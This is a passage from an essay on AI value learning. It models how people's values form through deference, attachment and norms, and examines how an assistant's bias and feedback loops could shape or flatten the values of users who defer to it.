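where w_p^j is the weight that person j gives to principle p. The solution is an average of other people's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to how much she values them. Suppose a girl values her mother at 4 and her aunt at 1, and they give group loyalty weights of 0.5 and 0.2. She settles on (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2)/5 = 0.44. Now that she is fairly loyal to the group, she also values its other members, so their weights enter the average and the process repeats. In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment to one caregiver ended up with that caregiver's values, and learners with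 a weak attachment ended up close to their group's average.

This resembles constitutive deference more than evidential deference. The girl listens to her mother because she loves her, and she would give a bigoted uncle as much influence as a wise one if she loved them equally. A modeller could replace α_j with an estimate of how reliable each person's moral judgment is, but the girl would then need a way to estimate that.

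### How feelings can change principles

Averaging can spread values through a society, but it can't produce any outside the range people already hold. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add internal alignment, in which a person adjusts her principles to fit her feelings about particular people. One of their examples is a father with homophobic views who learns that a close friend is gay.

To illustrate the adjustment with invented numbers, suppose the father gives group loyalty a weight of 0.6 and all people a weight of 0.1, and regards gay people as outsiders. He knows four insiders, whom he values at 0.7 each, and four outsiders. He values three of the outsiders at 0.1 each and the fourth, his friend, at 1.1, because affection adds 1. The weight on all people that best fits these four outsider values is their average, (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.1)/4 = 0.35. To keep valuing insiders at 0.7,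 he lowers the weight on group loyalty to 0.35. Although nobody has argued with him, after this one adjustment he values every other outsider more than three times as much as before.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated many generations, each learning from the one before. The simulations started with a strong preference for family and group. When a quarter of the people in each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, impartial principles became dominant after three generations. When people formed attachments mainly to those they met often, who were mostly from their own group, the same change took around ten generations. Without internal alignment, attachments caused little or no change, however many people formed them. An exemplar with saintly, impartial values could shift a society within one generation, but the shift grew only if later generations kept learning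 from her.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also describe a possible "moral ratchet effect". In their simulation, societies that began with impartial values kept them even when people formed new attachments within their own groups, because an impartial person already values her neighbours. But all the attachments in that simulation were positive. When the researchers gave an impartial individual a hatred of one person, her principles narrowed, so a society where people came to hate outsiders might well lose its impartiality. The simulations used no data from real people, so we can't use them to estimate how fast real societies change.

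In this model, the attachments φ come closest to being a part of a person's values that doesn't depend on anyone else's. The father's affection for his friend, for example, doesn't depend on what his family thinks. An AI that recorded only his stated principles would have missed this affection, which was about to change those principles.

### Caring about people and copying them

In the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, each person weighs other people's welfare, and their welfare doesn't depend on her values. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* uses a similar rule, which gives person i the utility

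u_i = Σ_j w_ij · x_j

where x_j is the personal welfare of person j. Since no utility appears on the right-hand side, nothing goes round in a circle.

Even here, behaviour can be a poor guide to how much someone cares. In an example from the primer, ten million rich people could each give $100 to a different poor person, who would gain about 100 times as much welfare as the giver lost. Suppose a rich woman values every other person's welfare at 0.001 times her own. Donating privately would lower her welfare by 1 unit, and she would value the recipient's gain at only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so she keeps her money. But a law that made all the rich give would bring others a net gain of roughly 99 units per donation, which over ten million donations is worth about 990,000 to her. An observer who saw only that she never donates could infer that her weight on others is below 0.01, and might wrongly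 expect her to vote against the law.

An AI can also lower people's total welfare by giving them something they all want. The primer describes two parents who could share the cost of an expensive toy. The child would gain 10 and each parent would lose 9. Each parent counts the child's welfare in full and ignores the other parent's, so each values the purchase at −9 + 10 = 1. All three want the toy, but buying it would change their total welfare by 10 − 9 − 9 = −8. Because unanimous agreement and welfare can conflict in this way, only under certain conditions does a welfare criterion rank outcomes as unanimous agreement would. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (Green, 2019) gives such conditions for criteria that combine people's preferences with their objective interests.

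Things are more complicated when people care about each other's utility as well as each other's welfare. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when such a system determines a unique utility function for each person over who gets what. Suppose dinner is worth a to Ana and b to Ben, and

Ana's utility = a + 0.8 × Ben's

Ben's utility = b + 0.5 × Ana's

Substituting one equation into the other gives Ana (a + 0.8b)/0.6 and Ben (b + 0.5a)/0.6, so both are happier when either eats well. If we change the weights to 2 and 1, the only solution gives Ana −(a + 2b) and Ben −(a + b). This implies that both become less happy when either eats better, even though they care deeply about each other. For two people, the equations give sensible answers only if the product of the weights is below 1. Bergstrom uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to extend the analysis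 to larger groups. In such a matrix, after a suitable choice of units, each person's own entry outweighs the combined entries for everyone else.

Caring about someone's utility is still different from constitutive deference. If Ben loves opera and Ana cares about him, she will buy him a ticket, but if she defers to him about music, she will want to go herself. The equations for the two can look alike, and an AI that mistook Ana's care for deference would keep sending her to operas she doesn't enjoy.

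### Averaging values with and without an anchor

We can return to the shelter and suppose that Ana and Ben defer constitutively, but not completely. Ana's value is one-fifth her own judgment and four-fifths Ben's value, and Ben's value is half his own judgment and half Ana's value:

Ana = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × Ben

Ben = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × Ana

Putting the first equation into the second gives Ben = 5 + 0.4 × Ben, so Ben's value is about 8.3 and Ana's is about 6.7. Ana, who privately thought the shelter worthless, now supports it. Her final value is a weighted average of the two anchors, with one-third of the weight on her own and two-thirds on Ben's. Her anchor gets more than the one-fifth weight she gave it because Ben's value, which she defers to, partly depends on hers.

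Social scientists have two standard models of how people might reach such values through repeated conversation. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including their own. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a version in which people also give some weight to their initial opinions in each update. The table applies both models to Ana and Ben, using the same weights.

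| Round | Ana and Ben under DeGroot's rule | Ana and Ben under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| 1 | 8 and 5 | 8 and 5 |
| 2 | 5.6 and 6.5 | 4 and 9 |
| 3 | 6.3 and 6.1 | 7.2 and 7 |
| In the long run | 6.2 and 6.2 | 6.7 and 8.3 |

Under DeGroot's rule, the group reaches a consensus as long as everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, and each person gives some weight to their own current opinion. But the initial judgments affect later opinions only through that consensus. If a persuasive stranger moved both Ana and Ben to 3 next year, they would stay at 3. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, they would drift back to 6.7 and 8.3 once the stranger had left, because their anchors would still be 0 and 10. Anchors could explain the conformity effects that disappeared within days, but people who had only complied in public would also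 have gone back to their old answers.

Now suppose that both defer completely. The equations become Ana = Ben and Ben = Ana, so both could be 0, or 10, or any other number. Because the equations don't determine any real values, more data about whom the two defer to won't help an AI find them. Under DeGroot's rule, the pair would swap opinions for ever, with Ana at 10 and Ben at 0 after one round and the reverse after two.

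A small anchor gives a unique answer, but that answer is very sensitive to the anchor's size. If Ana gives her own judgment a weight of 2% and Ben gives his 5%, they end up at about 7.1 and 7.2. If we swap the weights, they end up at about 2.8 and 2.9. An AI would have to measure these weights to within a percentage point or two to know whether Ana and Ben support the shelter. For people who defer this much, it may be more honest to say that their values are barely settled than to report a number.

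### An AI that defers to users who defer to it

An assistant that tries to adopt its user's values and a user who asks it what to think are in the same position as Ana and Ben. If the assistant defers completely and the user has any anchor, both end up at the user's anchor. But training may leave the assistant with a slight bias of its own. Suppose the user's own judgment is 10, and the assistant's value is a weighted average of the user's value, with weight 99%, and 0, with weight 1%.

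| Weight the user gives her own judgment | Her final value with an unbiased assistant | Her final value with the biased assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0% | Any number | 0 |

A small bias in the assistant hardly affects an independent user, but it completely determines the values of a user who defers to the assistant entirely. Engineers who tested the assistant only on independent people would therefore underestimate its effect on the people who rely on it most.

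The loop can also be slow to correct an early mistake. Suppose an unbiased assistant starts by wrongly estimating that the plan is worth 0 to a user whose anchor is 10. She gives her own judgment a weight of 1%, so after the first conversation her value is 0.1. The assistant adopts that value, and after the second conversation hers is 0.199. She needs 69 conversations to get halfway back to 10. Meanwhile, the two agree almost perfectly, so a test of whether the assistant matches its user's values would not detect the mistake.

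With many users, the loop also makes people more alike. Suppose half of an assistant's users have an anchor of 0 and half have an anchor of 10, the assistant adopts their average value, and each user gives her own judgment a weight of 10%. The assistant settles at 5 and the users settle at 4.5 and 5.5, so two groups that began 10 points apart end up 1 point apart. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* proposes using feedback from all users to continually make small changes to some of a model's internal parameters, to keep its behaviour socially acceptable. This could create such a loop, because if users take their moral views from the model, some of their feedback will reflect the model's earlier advice.

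*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a related problem about prediction. If Alice tries to predict Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, she enters an infinite loop. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein avoided the loop with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about agents who can consult the same device. But many different oracles would work, and the agents must share one, which Kosoy says amounts to designing them centrally. Similarly, a completely deferential user and her assistant can agree on any value, and in practice whoever chooses the assistant's starting value will decide which.

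### Making norms basic

Describing each person with a number may be a mistake. In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski proposes that AI systems should learn norms, meaning standards of correct behaviour. He argues that norms result from complex negotiation between people, so we needn't think of them as maximising any set of values. His main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly from adults who make mistakes and can't state most of the rules they follow. A machine that only imitated what people write would reproduce their typing errors, even though competent writers can usually recognise an error, including one they have just made.

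Demski concludes that no source of information about norms is perfect. Examples, rules and people's approval all help, but a teacher can be wrong and a dictionary can contain a misprint. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a later essay in the same series, connects this to the familiar alignment problem that engineers have no perfect measure of success for a machine to optimise. On this approach, a user's approval would be fallible evidence, which is sensible if she approves of whatever her assistant recommends.

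People also have norms about when to defer. Most think it correct to take a doctor's word about a dose, but strange to take her word on whether to forgive your brother. An AI that had learned such norms might judge that Ana is right to listen to Ben about the shelter, if he has worked in one, without calculating how much of her value is her own. But if people learn from the AI what counts as correct, the standard can drift. Such drift is mostly harmless in language, because nearly any usage works if everyone shares it. Jérémy, who reviewed Demski's proposal as part of a group of forum writers trying to imitate peer review, objects that language has no single correct usage. Two dialects can coexist, but the street will either have a shelter or not, and people who had no part in negotiating the norm may have to sleep outside.

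A more radical view is that people's values come from norms. In 2024, Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a theory of appropriateness, in which people decide how to act by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this. Economists usually take preferences as given, but in this theory they come from conventions, norms and institutions, along with biology. It implies that people find it hard to tell which of their values nearly all cultures share and which are local custom, because breaking one kind of rule feels as wrong as breaking the other and brings the same kind of punishment.

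Complete deference also looks less problematic when compared with following a convention. If everyone wants to drive on whichever side the others use, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right would satisfy their preferences equally well. British drivers still have a settled wish to drive on the left, because that convention became established in Britain. In the same way, a village whose members all defer to one another could have definite values, and an AI could learn them by looking at what the village does now. But it could not learn from those values whether it would be wrong to move the village to a different arrangement that everyone would come to accept just as fully.

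Reformers are the obvious problem for this theory. In the 1780s, Jeremy Bentham concluded that sex between men should not be a crime and that the suffering of animals matters morally, when few people around him believed either. A defender can reply that Bentham was following other conventions, such as giving reasons and treating like cases alike, and applying them where his neighbours had not. That may be true, but if the theory can explain both obedience and rebellion as following conventions, it needs to predict when each will happen. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' account of internal alignment attempts this by predicting that people will revise a principle when it clashes with their feelings about someone they know.

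An AI that learns norms and values from people will learn bad ones too, regardless of which come first. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. On a crowded street in New York, it might have learned to jostle. They argue that a description of what people do can't by itself justify a conclusion about what a machine ought to do. Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values doesn't help much, because people observe values in one another that they don't want to share.

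Kim and colleagues would instead tie machines to values such as honesty and fairness, and use observation mainly to find out facts. They call this anchoring, but unlike Ana's anchor, theirs are meant to hold for everyone. Taylor Olson, of Northwestern University, makes a similar proposal. A machine has to rely on what people tell it to keep up with changing social norms, but it should grasp basic moral norms without being told. Otherwise, whether it behaves ethically depends on who teaches it. Both proposals would stop an AI from following a whole community into cruelty. But someone has to choose the fixed values, and if the theory of appropriateness is right, the people choosing can't easily tell basic moral norms from the customs of their profession.

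### Taking moral views on trust

Philosophers disagree about whether moral deference is a defect. If it is, an AI might reasonably try to correct it. In 2009, Alison Hills described Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Eleanor asks a reliable friend instead of thinking them through, and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why eating meat is wrong and to work out what to think about similar cases. If someone offers her a leather coat, she will have to ask again. Hills holds that good people respond to the reasons that make an act right, which Eleanor fails to do when she relies on her friend's word.

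Sarah McGrath thinks that our unease about Eleanor is a puzzle for moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If such facts exist, asking someone who knows them should be no stranger than asking for directions. In practice, McGrath adds, it is also hard to check whether a moral adviser is reliable. We can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but our only evidence that a moral adviser's verdicts are right comes from moral judgments like our own. The son can find out whether his father's doctor usually predicts recoveries correctly, but he has no similar way to find out whether his priest is usually right about letting people die.

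Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that there is nothing wrong with moral testimony in general. People often ask friends for moral advice, especially when a decision is difficult or they suspect that self-interest is distorting their judgment, and we usually think well of them for asking. In her view, the strange cases seem strange for other reasons. For example, someone who has to ask whether cruelty is wrong has already gone badly astray, whether or not testimony is a good source of moral knowledge.

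David Enoch argued in 2014 that deference can be a duty. His example is a citizen who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and regret it later. The citizen has a friend with a better record, and Enoch argues that he should defer to the friend if doing so would make him less likely to support an unjust war. Suppose the son, who is wrong twice as often as his priest, has to decide whether to report a colleague. If he relies on his own judgment in order to become wiser, the colleague bears the extra risk of a mistake.

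These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Hills is concerned with what Eleanor loses by deferring, while Enoch is concerned with the risk to other people if she doesn't. This suggests that an AI adviser should give reasons along with its verdicts, so that users can act well now while coming to understand more. McGrath's practical difficulty is harder to avoid. People could compare an AI's verdicts with their own in cases where they feel certain, but agreement there wouldn't show that the AI is right in the difficult cases, where they want its help. And if users have learned their certainties from the AI, its verdicts will match theirs whether or not it is right.

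### Whose judgment an AI should serve

Suppose the street is voting on the shelter while Ana is away, and her assistant can vote for her. She would want it to vote for anything she values above 5. Her anchor for the shelter is 0, her present value is 6.7, and Ben's present value is 8.3. Nobody knows what she would think of it after long reflection.

If the assistant served only Ana's anchor, it would vote against. This would ignore four-fifths of the rule by which she forms her values, even though it might seem to respect her as an individual. Many religious people would object strongly to a machine that ignored their faith's teaching and served whatever they would have wanted without it. The anchor still has a special role, because it often includes the reason for deferring. If Ana follows Ben because she believes that he is kind, the assistant can use her own concern for kindness to judge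 when his authority should end. For example, his authority would not cover a vote to close the shelter in midwinter out of spite.

An assistant that serves the authority Ana chose must decide which version of Ben to follow. In a comment on Armstrong's *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017), Kosoy argued that an agent designing a new agent should, by definition, make it follow the utility function that the designer has now. Kosoy was discussing inconsistency, but we can apply the idea to Ana in two ways. If the assistant freezes the number 6.7, it will ignore anything Ben learns later. If it freezes the rule that what Ben values counts for four-fifths, it could make Ana's values easier to satisfy by changing Ben's mind, without trying to influence Ana. To prevent this, the assistant could follow what Ben would have valued without its influence, but it would then have to estimate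 what that is.

An assistant could also infer a person's values from her group. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns what values such as benevolence mean to a society as a whole, then sorts people into clusters that weigh those values differently. It assumes that people nearly agree on what the values mean, as in medicine. Suppose two neighbours both score the shelter 9 for benevolence and 2 for security. If one gives benevolence 70% of the weight and the other gives it 30%, with the rest going to security, they value the shelter at 6.9 and 4.1. For someone who takes most of her values from her church, the church's cluster is a good first guess at her weights. But the weights describe what the church's members prefer, not whom they listen to, so if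 the church split over the shelter, the method couldn't predict which side she would follow.

If Ana's deference is evidential, reflection has a clear purpose. The assistant can help her find out whether Ben has been right before, and whether he formed his view independently or took it from her. If her deference is constitutive, Ben's record may not matter to her, and she has to consider whether she wants to go on being someone who follows him. *New year, new research agenda post* proposes to model people in a way that includes their preferences about how an AI should model them. Ana might say, for instance, that the assistant should treat her as Ben's follower on charity but not on how to bring up her children, which would settle much of how to model her. But she might also say that the assistant should model her in whatever way Ben thinks best. If Ben says it should model him in whatever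 way Ana thinks best, their deference is circular again.

In the shelter vote, the assistant should probably follow her present value and vote in favour. That value combines her judgment with that of someone she chose, and she can tell the assistant to do otherwise next time. The case for reflection is stronger if Ben's view rests on a mistake she would want to know about, or if the decision can't be undone.

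An assistant can also protect a person's anchor without serving only that anchor. It can ask for her opinion before giving its own, and record her answer. It can tell her when its advice is based mostly on the approval of people who had already taken its advice. If she gives a rating, both of them can later see how far she has moved. If she can't give one, the assistant should be especially careful about offering a verdict, because she may adopt the first number it mentions.
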